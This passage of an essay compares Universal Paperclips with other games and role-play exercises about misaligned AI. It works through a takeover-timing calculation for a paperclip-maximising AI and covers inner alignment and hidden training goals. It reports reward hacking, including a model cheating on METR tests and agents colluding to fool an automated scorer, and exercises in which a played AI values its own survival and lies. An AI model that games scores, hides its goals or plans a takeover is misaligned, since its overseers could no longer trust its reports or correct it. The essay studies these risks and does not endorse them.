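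The difference matters at the end of the game, when the AI dismantles itself to make the last few clips. If a clip counted for more the longer it lasted, the AI might do better to keep some machines to protect the clips from decay. Machines that took up 1% of all matter would be worth keeping if they made the clips made from the other 99% last just over 1% longer.

The game also changes the order of events. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, describes an AI that makes itself more intelligent in order to produce more paperclips, uses the extra intelligence to improve itself again, and soon far surpasses humans. It converts the Earth only after this "intelligence explosion". In Lantz's game, the AI's computing power depends on Trust, so it is still short of processors when it takes over. It does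 so with a single invention, which grew out of an advertising jingle.

The entry also allows that in a society that already relies heavily on AI, a machine of roughly human ability might take over using "some relatively narrow-domain trick". The HypnoDrones are a trick of this kind. Doubting that an intelligence explosion could happen is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the game's plot, though someone may also doubt that drones could hypnotize people.

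The human supervisors are the least convincing part of the game. In Bostrom's scenario people might switch the machine off, but Lantz's supervisors have no switch. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, the economist Joshua Gans argued that a paperclip takeover depends on important assumptions and is less likely than people outside economics believe. Lantz's rules also contain assumptions, including that the supervisors never refuse a gift and that no other AI competes with the player's until the probes rebel. Players can't change these conditions, so they can't find out how much the takeover depends on them.

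### Why the AI waits

In WIRED, Yudkowsky mainly praised the AI's strategy of waiting until it can win without a long fight.

Suppose an AI cares only about the total number of paperclips it makes. If a takeover has a 50% chance of working today and a 99% chance in a year, and a failed attempt means permanent shutdown, waiting almost doubles the number of paperclips the AI can expect to make. The one-year delay matters very little if converting the universe will take billions of years.

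Waiting is less attractive if the AI might lose its chance. Its makers could replace it with a newer model with a different goal, or a rival AI could take over first. If the AI had a 60% chance of surviving the year with its goal intact, its chance of success would be 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59%. That is only a little better than acting at once. If the chance of surviving were 50%, acting at once would be slightly better.

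Neither danger exists in the first stage of *Universal Paperclips*, where the player can leave the game open for a week and come back to the same supervisors. AI companies now release new models every few months. Yudkowsky is right about an AI that has as much time as it needs, but an AI with the same goal and less time might gamble. If the gamble failed, people would get a warning, which the supervisors in Lantz's game never do.

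### A goal nobody chose

Yudkowsky is much less happy with the usual version of the paperclip story, in which someone orders an AI to make paperclips and it does what they had in mind but far too much of it. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*, for instance, traced the game to the idea of "an ever-more efficient automated paperclip factory". In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that the usual version was a misunderstanding and that the lesson people drew from it was false.

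Researchers call the popular version of the story a failure of *outer alignment*, meaning that people gave the AI the wrong goal. According to the Alignment Forum entry, Yudkowsky has said that the story was meant to be about *inner alignment*. In that version, people aim for a sensible goal, but the AI ends up with a different one that looks completely arbitrary to them.

This could happen because developers train a modern AI by rewarding its behaviour and can't just write a goal into it. If a company tries to make an AI helpful by training it on ratings of its answers, an AI that wants to help people would earn high ratings. So would one that wants high ratings, or one that wants to produce certain patterns of words that the raters happened to like. As long as all three give the same answers, the company can't use the ratings to tell them apart. They would behave very differently if they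 became powerful enough to do as they liked, and the third might fill the galaxy with a pattern nobody asked for.

The later name "squiggle maximizer" is meant to prevent the misunderstanding. It refers to an AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular shapes, which might look like paperclips. People naturally imagine a customer for paperclips because they are a product, but nobody would order molecular squiggles.

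Some readers objected to the new name, arguing that the two names now stand for different ideas and that the paperclip story is still a good one for beginners. One asked why an AI would end up making squiggles. Squiggles are only an example in Yudkowsky's argument, which applies to any goal that comes out of training and leaves no room for people.

The story's original meaning is harder to establish. In March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list about a machine "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". His point there, the orthogonality thesis, was that this goal seems stupid only to someone with human morals. That leaves open how the machine got its goal. In a paper from the same year, Bostrom blames a mistake by the programmers but doesn't describe it, so his account fits either version.

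The Alignment Forum entry's editors became more careful as they revised it. They first stated as fact that the story was about inner alignment, then changed this to "Yudkowsky has since stated". They first credited the paperclip idea to Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and finally to Yudkowsky's mailing list post. The correction is more useful for describing the danger than for establishing the history.

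*Universal Paperclips* can't show this danger, because the player has to know the goal in order to pursue it, and sees a button labelled "Make Paperclip" before doing anything else. In the squiggle story, the important events happen before the point where Lantz's game starts, when developers train an AI, watch it behave well and wrongly conclude that it shares their goals. The game's supervisors also seem to want paperclips, since they pay for more wire when the AI runs out, so the game follows the version of the story that Yudkowsky rejects.

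Value drift comes closer to the squiggle problem, because nobody chooses what the rebel probes want, but those probes start out with the right goal. A game about the squiggle problem would have to hide the machine's goal and let the player judge the machine only by its behaviour. Several later games do something like this by making the player a developer.

### Models trained on human text

The AI systems that most people now use are language models, and their makers do not start by giving them a goal. *Persona selection model*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that an AI assistant is "grown" from large amounts of data rather than programmed like ordinary software. In the first phase of training, the model learns to predict how a piece of text continues, whether it is a news article, a computer program or an argument on an internet forum. To predict a conversation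 well, the model has to work out how the people in it would talk.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to play many characters in this phase, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this view, someone who chats with an AI is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Marks and his colleagues therefore recommend thinking about an AI's behaviour partly in terms of human psychology. They also suggest adding more AI characters to the training data that, unlike Lantz's paperclip machine, are good.

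Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point against the paperclip argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that people who worry about AI often assume that it must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He said Anthropic's researchers had found models to be far more complicated, with a wide range of humanlike motives picked up from human writing. He thought later training mostly selects among these motives rather than creating a new goal.

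Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, though one participant in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, called that accusation false. Yudkowsky has responded to criticism like Amodei's by saying that he used a single goal because it is easier to explain. He argued that a superintelligence with the goals of making both paperclips and staples, or with a hundred different goals, would be just as dangerous.

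He is right that adding staples doesn't help anyone. But Amodei's claim is also about which motives an AI has, and humanlike motives could include concern for people. Suppose an AI has a hundred goals, one of them human welfare, and divides all the matter in the game's universe equally among them. People would get 1%, which is as much matter as 5 × 10^25 Earths. If the AI put everything into whichever goal gave it the most value per gram, people might get nothing.

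A lot therefore depends on whether an AI is satisfied with a limited amount of each thing it wants. Training on human text gives some reason to expect humanlike motives, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will balance them sensibly, and human writing includes plenty of ruthless characters. Anthropic sells the models it describes, so people outside the company need to check its account of the models' character.

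### Do models make the same mistake every time?

A paperclip maximizer is consistent. If someone could run Bostrom's story thirty times, the machine would be after paperclips every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models go wrong in this consistent way or fail more randomly. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and then divided its errors into two parts:

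error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, so it is high when the model keeps making the same mistake. *Variance* measures how much its answers differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues calculated the share of the total error that comes from variance, which they call *error-incoherence*. A score of 0 means the model is wrong in the same way every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

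Their coding task shows how this works. A model tries to fix a fault in some software, and gets 1 for each test that its program passes and 0 for each that it fails. With a single test, the numbers come out like this:

| Attempts that pass | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

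The model in the bottom row is by far the most reliable and also the most incoherent. A high incoherence score means that when a model does fail, another attempt may well succeed, not that the model fails often.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Besides the coding task, they gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became.

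Hard questions usually need more reasoning, so their difficulty could have caused this. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. A paperclip maximizer would have a single view on being switched off, though it might lie about it.

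Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point on a mathematical surface. These models had only one aim, so they are a simple stand-in for a single-goal machine. Even so, variance made up most of their error as they grew larger.

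Hägele and colleagues expect that AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that an AI will be less likely to pursue one wrong goal consistently. Their work is only indirect evidence against the picture in *Universal Paperclips*. An AI could be devoted to paperclips and still make random mistakes about chemistry, so an exam measures its abilities more than its goals. The researchers also found that combining several attempts made the results less incoherent, so a group of AIs that checked each other's work might pursue a goal more steadily than any one of them alone. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may pursue a goal consistently for longer.

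### When the score beats the instructions

An AI can ignore what people tell it without having one lifelong goal. Developers often train and test models with automated scores, and a model can learn to raise its score without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and Hägele and colleagues think their results make it more important to work on.

In a June 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough that its result depended on how the cheating was scored. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, was estimating the model's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours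 when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at that length, so the gap can't show exactly how often the model cheated.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents worked together to trick the automated scorer of a hacking test and did things they recognised were outside their assigned tasks.

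This makes Amodei's argument less reassuring, because humanlike motives don't rule out cheating. A student who copies an answer in an exam may care about many other things, but during the exam the mark matters more to them than the rules.

An AI that chases a score differs from a paperclip maximizer because a false count would satisfy it. It is more like the player on MetaFilter who typed code into the browser to swap processors for memory than like the AI in *Universal Paperclips*. It could still be dangerous, because access to more computers makes a score easier to change, and the people who might correct the score are obstacles.

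An AI that learns in training to put its score above its instructions doesn't fit neatly into either version of the paperclip story. Developers choose the score, as in the version about a badly chosen order, but they don't ask the AI to put it above their instructions, so nobody chose that priority. Yudkowsky may therefore have been too quick to dismiss the lesson about bad orders, since a poorly designed score can lead an AI to learn the unwanted priority.

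According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. It has asked the companies to keep systematic records and to investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers, to establish what "motives" lay behind the AI's behaviour and how training and use had produced them. The motive of Lantz's AI needs no such investigation because the game prints it on a button.

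The incidents on record don't look much like the patient strategy Yudkowsky praised. In the cases METR described, agents broke rules to do better on a test, and people found out. That is some evidence that today's systems are not quietly waiting for their chance, but it is weak, because companies can only record misbehaviour that somebody has noticed.

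## Other computer games about misaligned AI, 2018 to 2026

In most of the games that followed *Universal Paperclips*, the player is a human who builds, trains or sells an AI. Real developers have to judge an AI by its behaviour without seeing its goal. These games could show that danger, which Lantz's game can't, but few of them do. More often, a counter on the screen represents the AI and rises when people are careless.

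### Playing as the AI

Apart from adaptations such as *Machine Learning Simulator*, Lantz's game has hardly any successors on computers. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys ways of imagining the future of AI and singles out *Universal Paperclips* for letting players experience the orthogonality thesis. The other games he lists are *The Red Strings Club* (2018), which raises questions about machine ethics through dialogue, and *Stellaris* (2016), where AI is one of many technologies available to a player building a galactic empire.

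*Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, a LessWrong post, proposes a tabletop role-playing game in which the players together play an AI that secretly wants to take over the world, and a game master plays everyone else. The post addresses how people can play a mind cleverer than their own, a problem Lantz did not address. The players may pause the action and talk for as long as they like, which represents the AI's speed. Each time the AI improves itself, they gain a token that lets them undo a move that went badly, as if the AI had foreseen the result and never made it.

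*The Treacherous Turn* is a tabletop game about a misaligned AI. The closest computer game to a successor to *Universal Paperclips* may be an unfinished one. A developer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, made four prototypes of a strategy game about AI risk, found none of them fun, and then turned to an incremental game somewhat like *Universal Paperclips*.

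### A race between civilizations

*Civilization V* (2010) is a strategy game in which each player leads a nation from ancient times to the modern age. In January 2018, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which researches catastrophes that could wipe out humanity, released "Superintelligence", a free modification (mod) for the game. CSER names Shahar Avin as the project's manager and Shai Shapira as its developer.

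In the ordinary game, a player can win through science by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. In the mod, players collect AI research points instead, and the first nation to collect enough builds a superintelligence and wins. But research by any nation also raises a global counter called "AI risk". The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod* explains that when the counter fills up, a rogue AI appears and everyone loses at once. Players can slow the counter by building safety labs in their own cities or by paying city states, which are small independent powers, to build them. They can also negotiate AI treaties with each other, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects.

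The counter fills at 800 points, and one nation can do little to slow it. If six nations have two research labs each, and each lab adds one point of risk per turn, the counter rises by 12 a turn and fills in 67 turns. If one nation closes both its labs, the counter takes 80 turns. That nation has given up its own chance of a scientific victory for a delay of 13 turns, which its rivals can use for research. Avin told The Verge that investing in safety is "in some sense altruistic" and that he and his colleagues tried to reproduce this.

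A losing nation has even less reason to hold back, because the rules make defeat by a rogue AI no worse for it than defeat by a neighbour. This is misleading because, as *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* points out about a similar rule in another design, almost any human winner would be far better for the losers than an AI that wipes them out.

The pressure to take risks depends on how the rest of the game is going. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod*, the reviewer was so far ahead of the other nations that he felt no pressure. He could ignore military AI, which would have given him an advantage in war but raised the risk, and wait until he could build safety centres. Avin told The Verge that a player stuck between two aggressive neighbours finds it very hard to manage AI risk because the wars use up the resources. Both are single players'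 impressions, but together they suggest that struggling players learn the most from the mod.

The reviewer's main complaint was that players know exactly when disaster will strike. At 700 points they can see that they have 100 left. If the limit were hidden and equally likely to lie anywhere between 400 and 1,200, a nation that let the counter reach 700 would already have run a 38% risk of losing. That would be closer to the real problem, in which nobody knows how much time is left. The reviewer admitted that losing a game as long as *Civilization* at an unpredictable moment might not be much fun.

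The mod's rules cover the race well, but it explains why a superintelligence would be dangerous only in text. Gamepur's *Civilization V Receives ‘Superintelligence’ Technology Mod From University of Cambridge* lists "Orthogonality Thesis" among the new technologies. Players research Bostrom's claim alongside other inventions to unlock buildings, and they don't have to understand it. The mod adds explanations to the game's built-in encyclopedia, but the Rock Paper Shotgun reviewer found them only after he had finished playing. He would have preferred an adviser character who brought up the arguments when they mattered.

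Avin also wanted to learn from the players. He told MIT Technology Review that his team was testing its own understanding of the risk and how people respond when they make decisions about AI themselves. A closed group of testers had mixed reactions, partly because such abstract ideas are hard to make concrete, according to the talk abstract in the Civic Tech Field Guide. In his later survey, Avin concluded that video games don't do enough to let people imagine the future together, and he turned to live role-play.

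### Training an AI by feedback

*The Alignment Game* is a small browser game that the user willsh1997 put on Hugging Face. The player reads an AI's answer to an ethical question and either rewards or corrects it, which changes the AI's later answers. This is a simple imitation of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

The instructions don't mention any way to lose. The player is supposed to notice that an AI's values depend on who trains it, but that lesson comes from the text. After a few scenarios, the player is invited to imagine how someone with completely different values would have trained the same AI. The rules could have taught this lesson by having two players each train a copy of the AI and then compare the copies.

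The text of *The Alignment Game* explains that a real AI learns to predict which responses humans will approve, and that an AI good at this needn't share its trainer's values. The game doesn't develop this more worrying idea. Instead, the player's values "gradually shape the AI's behavior", and nothing goes wrong as long as those values are good. The misalignment it lets the player explore is between different groups of people. To show the kind Yudkowsky worries about, where the training itself produces a goal nobody wanted, the game would need an AI that gave perfect answers for ten rounds and then did something else.

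### Running an AI company

In *AI Dev Tycoon*, a downloadable game by a developer called maltebyte, the player starts with a tiny research lab in the 1960s and spends several decades designing models, buying hardware and competing with other labs. The danger is that a rival will be first to build a sentient or self-improving AI. Nothing in the game's description suggests that the player's own AI might have the wrong goal. The developer warns that some of the numbers are "game logic" and not scientifically accurate. An EA Forum member used Anthropic's Claude to build another simple game with the same name, which adds political pressures.

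Safety matters more in *AI Lab*, a browser game that appeared in April 2026. It is an incremental game like Lantz's, but the player runs the laboratory. mmilovanovic87 (2026) wanted to make the conflict between capability and safety "feel real, not just something you read about". The first part takes about 20 minutes. The player trains models and buys computing power while the models' alignment decays, and the player has to release something useful before the company's income collapses.

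In the first release of *AI Lab*, an incremental game listed on IncrementalDB, players lose revenue if they build too fast without working on alignment. The developer planned to add rivals in the second part, so that players would also risk falling behind if they built too slowly.

Players learn something from these rules, because they are tempted to skip alignment work and lose money if they do. But the rules also make safety profitable, and a company that loses money whenever its models are misaligned will fix them out of self-interest. The AI in *Universal Paperclips* is profitable and popular until it takes over, so a player who had learned from *AI Lab* to watch the income figure would see nothing wrong with it.

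In *AI Magnate*, another free game about running an AI company, the company's safety record is part of the final score. According to IncrementalDB, the other four parts are readiness for human-level AI, model quality, research breakthroughs and financial performance. The player can also go bankrupt. If the five parts counted equally, a company with a terrible safety record could still score 80%. Players could reasonably conclude that safety can be traded against profit, as some companies may see it, but a real catastrophe would wipe out the other four parts too.

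### A round of 404: Alignment Not Found

*404: Alignment Not Found* is a tabletop game for four to eight players, designed by a group of Stanford students, Becerra, Khatri and colleagues, in *Project 1*. But the students first tested it on a computer, with language models as the players. In the game, everyone works at the same AI lab. Most players are "aligned" researchers, but one, or two in a game of seven or eight, is secretly an Accelerationist who wants the lab to release its model whatever the danger.

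A round starts with a news card that may change the rules for that turn. The players secretly choose TRAIN or SAFE, then reveal their choices together. TRAIN earns the player Credit and raises a shared counter called Doom, while SAFE lowers it. The players discuss what they have seen, then all point at once to the person they want to fire. Whoever loses the vote reveals their role. The aligned side wins by firing the Accelerationists, but a researcher can also win personally by collecting enough Credit.

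"Race Pressure" from other labs also raises Doom automatically. If Doom passes 10 this way, the players get one round to bring it back down. If they fail, the model ships and the Accelerationists win. This became the designers' favorite moment.

Take a table of eight with Doom at 11, and assume for simplicity that each TRAIN adds one point and each SAFE removes one. The two Accelerationists choose TRAIN. The result depends on how many of the six researchers are tempted by the Credit:

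| Researchers who choose TRAIN | Doom afterwards | What happens | Accelerationists among those who trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | The game continues | 2 out of 2 |
| 1 | 9 | The game continues | 2 out of 3 |
| 2 | 11 | The model ships | 2 out of 4 |

One researcher can take the Credit without ending the world, and each of the six may hope to be that one. Doing so also makes the Accelerationists harder to identify. If only the Accelerationists train, the other players know exactly whom to fire. If one researcher trains too, there are three suspects, and a random vote hits an innocent person a third of the time.

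The designers understood how much the game relies on this cover. An early news card called BREAKTHROUGH doubled the Doom from training but not the Credit. Ordinary researchers then had no reason to train, so anyone who did was obviously an Accelerationist. The designers rebalanced the cards so that each one would either tempt the researchers or put pressure on all the players.

Players could learn all of this from the rules without reading anything about AI. The model itself does nothing. Doom is a number, and the rules make it a disaster to release the model when doom is at 10. The designers were more interested in people, and suggested in their introduction that the biggest alignment problem may sometimes be the humans in charge.

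Their trials with language models raise doubt about whether a game's rules can be fully separated from its wording. While the team was adjusting Race Pressure, the aligned side won only 20% of games in a version with fatalistic instructions. When the instructions were about containing the danger, the models all chose SAFE and the aligned side won every time. The team went through seven versions of Race Pressure in this period, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The models also probably followed each other more than people would, and 74% of first-round votes were pile-ons.

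Becerra and colleagues found a problem with human players that hadn't shown up with the models. Their classmates couldn't take in the rules, and some were unsure whether the limit was 10 or more than 10. The game became fun in the second half, once people had learned the routine. The team cut the rules to about half their length and put the news cards in a fixed order, with the simplest first.

### Whether the player should be able to win

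One developer asked on LessWrong how a game could convey that alignment is difficult and that optimism is a poor default. A commenter suggested giving players optimistic choices that end badly, or making the game almost unwinnable. The commenter also thought explanations should be very short, because if players don't learn an idea by playing, the game isn't really about that idea.

Another reply described a browser game about sustainable fishing. The game was meant to teach the value of dividing up the catch in advance, but after half an hour the player was bored and still hadn't reached that part. The *Civilization* mod has the same weakness, since everything it adds comes late in a very long game.

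Others wanted players to have a real chance of winning. An EA Forum proposal for a game about the head of an AI company included dozens of endings, mostly apocalyptic, but its author insisted that the player should be able to reach a good one. The author reasoned that if no good future were possible, people's estimates of the chance of doom would be much closer to 100%. One commenter on *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* doubted that an opponent smarter than the players could be fun, because losing isn't fun. Another replied that something you can't lose is a toy, not a game.

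Mike Cook, who created Angelina, an AI that designs games, made a more basic objection in January 2018. A MetaFilter discussion, *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), quotes his blog post about the *Civilization* mod. Cook wrote that the rogue AI "will always happen unless players avert it", though the rules could have made it only a possibility. He thought the mod's message was that AI is fundamentally unsafe and that safety labs, presumably modelled on CSER, are the answer. He was especially uneasy because players might take the rules more seriously with Cambridge's name attached. Rock Paper Shotgun reported that he thought the mod looked more like branding for the centre than public education. Its reviewer disagreed that the mod exaggerated the danger.

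Cook is right that a player who loses at 800 points has only discovered a number that Avin and Shapira chose. The difficulty of an almost unwinnable game is also the designer's choice. A designer who thought alignment was easy could sell it to the player as a cheap upgrade in the first five minutes.

Leaving the rogue AI to chance helps less than it seems to, because the designer still chooses the odds. A teacher of game theory proposed on LessWrong that the player and three computer-controlled companies should each decide how much risk to take. Whoever took more risk than the others would score higher if the world survived. If, for example, a cautious company had a 2% chance of ending the world and a reckless one had a 10% chance, the world would survive 92% of the time with four cautious companies (0.98⁴). That would fall to 85% if one company became reckless, and to 66% if all four did.

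Someone in that discussion conceded that the game wouldn't show why AI is dangerous, but thought it would help explain why companies find it hard to cooperate. This seems the best defence of the *Civilization* mod too. The link between unsafe AI research and disaster is built into the rules. But no rule makes a player with hostile neighbours neglect safety, and Avin seems to have been surprised when it happened. Players can learn from the mod how rivalry would make a dangerous technology harder to control, but they need other reasons to believe that the technology is dangerous.

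The second idea in *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas* is a mod for *StarCraft*, a war game that people play against each other online. A player who builds a supercomputer can summon a stranger from a higher skill level to help. The stranger may be aligned, which means they win if the summoner wins, or unaligned, which means they win only if everyone else loses. Alignment research centres improve the odds of getting an aligned stranger, but only the stranger knows which kind they are.

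The summoner can surround the supercomputer with tanks and threaten to destroy it, which would throw the stranger out of the game. The summoner then decides how many units to lend. Helpful behaviour proves little, because an unaligned stranger would also help until it had enough units to rebel. The designer still sets the odds that the stranger is unaligned, but no rule determines whether the tanks are enough. That depends on whether the stranger, who is the better player, can find a way past them. The post describes this game only as an idea. Of these designs, it comes closest to the position of a developer who can't see a machine's goal.

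### Encultured AI's plan to test AIs in a game

Encultured AI, a company co-founded by Andrew Critch, wanted to use a game to study how AIs behave. In *Announcing Encultured AI*, he and Nick Hay described an online world where many people would have fun in different ways and researchers could introduce experimental AIs. If an AI spoiled the fun, by wrecking what players had built or by changing the game's culture in ways they disliked, that would be a reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. They hoped eventually to challenge the leading AI companies to build an AI that could play in a way humans would endorse.

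They also promised to reward cooperation more than other games do, to avoid creating characters that could suffer, and to keep any self-improving AI from escaping onto the internet.

One commenter asked why the team didn't put an AI into a popular game such as *Minecraft*, since a new game could fail because too few people liked it. Another replied that the team included an experienced professional game developer. The test itself has a further problem, because an AI that behaves well in the game might, like the one in *Universal Paperclips*, have nothing to gain yet from behaving badly.

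The game seems never to have come out, so the plan didn't get as far as that problem. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* describes a company building a platform for AI safety experiments and doesn't mention players. Foresight Institute's biography *Andrew Critch* says that Encultured now does business as HealthcareAgents.

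## Role-play exercises about the race to build advanced AI, 2019 to 2026

In a *tabletop exercise*, people play governments, companies or AIs in a scenario, and a facilitator decides the results of their actions. Armies have trained officers with similar wargames since the late 18th century. The best-documented exercise about AI is *Intelligence Rising*, which Shahar Avin was already developing when he managed the *Civilization V* mod. He got the idea in 2017 from a three-person role-play in Oxford about the future of AI, which, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well".

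At first, players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) includes the ending of a game in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but most people were content because they received a basic income, and China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had also developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

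### The rules of Intelligence Rising

A research team gave the game fixed rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 and moved it online in 2020. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the version people played from then until 2024.

The game has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A game takes about four hours and covers ten to fourteen years in two-year turns.

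On each turn, a team chooses two *policy actions* and decides what its AI researchers will work on. A policy action can be anything the players can describe, such as proposing a treaty, lobbying a government or spying on a rival. Research moves the team along a *technology tree*, a chart showing which technologies a team needs before it can develop others. One branch covers AI that understands language and the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments.

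The tree has four levels, and the last one leads to "radically transformative AI". CSER uses this term for AI that could change most of the important parts of life so drastically that the change would be practically irreversible. In the game, it can be a single AI agent that pursues goals or a large set of AI services that together have a similar effect on society.

Working on safety mainly requires teams to give up other things they could have done. New uses of AI create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce through their actions. A company that uses one policy action to address the disinformation its product has caused has only one left for two years of lobbying, bargaining and spying. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but under some conditions everyone loses.

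### One turn, worked through

In the 2019 rules, a team has a limited number of researchers, counted in units of "talent", and rolls one die for each unit it assigns to a project. Suppose Alphabet and Tencent have six units each and want the same new technology. For simplicity, assume that a die succeeds on a five or a six and that one success is enough.

The turn begins with negotiation. The two governments, still dealing with unemployment from last turn's products, ask the companies to slow down. Alphabet and Tencent promise each other that they will put only three units of talent into the new technology and leave the other three on existing products.

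Each team then commits to its policy actions and its research without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep either secret. Alphabet therefore has to decide whether to keep its promise. These are the chances of each result:

| | Only Alphabet succeeds | Only Tencent succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 21% | 21% | 50% |
| Alphabet secretly uses all six | 27% | 6% | 64% |
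| Both secretly use all six | 8% | 8% | 83% |

Cheating makes Alphabet only slightly more likely to get ahead, but much less likely to be left behind. The same is true if Tencent cheats. Alphabet then has a 27% chance of being left behind if it keeps its promise and an 8% chance if it doesn't. Neither company has to be greedy to break the promise. If both break it, neither gains an advantage over the other, and the governments probably lose the delay they asked for.

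Finally, the facilitator resolves all the choices at once. Dice rolls determine the research results, but the facilitator has to judge actions that no formula covers. For example, if Alphabet uses a policy action to spy on Tencent's laboratory, the facilitator looks at each team's "cyber power", one of several scores in the game, and decides what the spies find. The facilitator then tells teams privately about the results of their secret projects, describes how the world has changed, and starts the next turn.

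The facilitator also has to judge how safe an advanced AI is once a team has built it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't all judge safety in the same way.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox ran 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play. For their study, each separately listed what policymakers should know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines recurred, and how running the game had changed their views. Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who hadn't run any of the games, then led a session in which they sorted their answers into groups.

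The facilitators found that racing destabilised the simulated world, often well before anyone built radically transformative AI. Countries reached agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game. The facilitators concluded that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding a catastrophe.

In most games, the companies also created problems faster than the governments could deal with them. Governments tended to make policy after something had gone wrong, and even those that planned ahead often did too little to keep up.

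These observations are useful as a list of things that can happen, but are weaker evidence of how often they happen. The facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied mostly on memory for the rest. They had also designed the game and shared experiences for years, so their three opinions aren't independent. They acknowledge these problems and admit that they push the story in particular directions, sometimes unintentionally.

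Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed the game so that companies will race ahead and cause trouble unless governments act early, so readers learn little from companies outpacing slow governments. It is more informative that the people playing governments were so often slow, because no rule stopped them from acting on the first turn.

The players weren't typical of the public or of governments. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry about AI risk, and groups usually heard about the other games by word of mouth. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Their knowledge made the play more realistic, but many probably expected a dangerous race before they played. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) went too far in reporting that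 the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, since many of the players were already alarmed.

### Playing out AI 2027

In April 2025, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one of them terrible for humanity. The project also runs an exercise that starts from the same forecast, in which players can reach other endings.

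In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes a session with about a dozen people. Two played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI, which became more capable every round. Each half-hour round covered a few months.

Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The AI could have shared human values, but his roll made it put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The dice allow the AI to have a hidden goal, which *Universal Paperclips* lacks. If the person playing the AI keeps the roll secret, the other players can judge the AI only by its behavior. That person can also lie to them, which a counter of "AI risk" cannot simulate.

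A human is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence. Steven Adler, who played the AI, pointed out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Outwitting him doesn't show that the other players could outwit a real one, so the facilitator has to decide how much cleverer the AI would have been.

Another player has described two versions of the exercise. In the first, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause development. The humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried country, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed this to China having much less leverage than the United States. With only one game of each, luck or the particular players could also explain the difference.

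### Exercises for current and former officials

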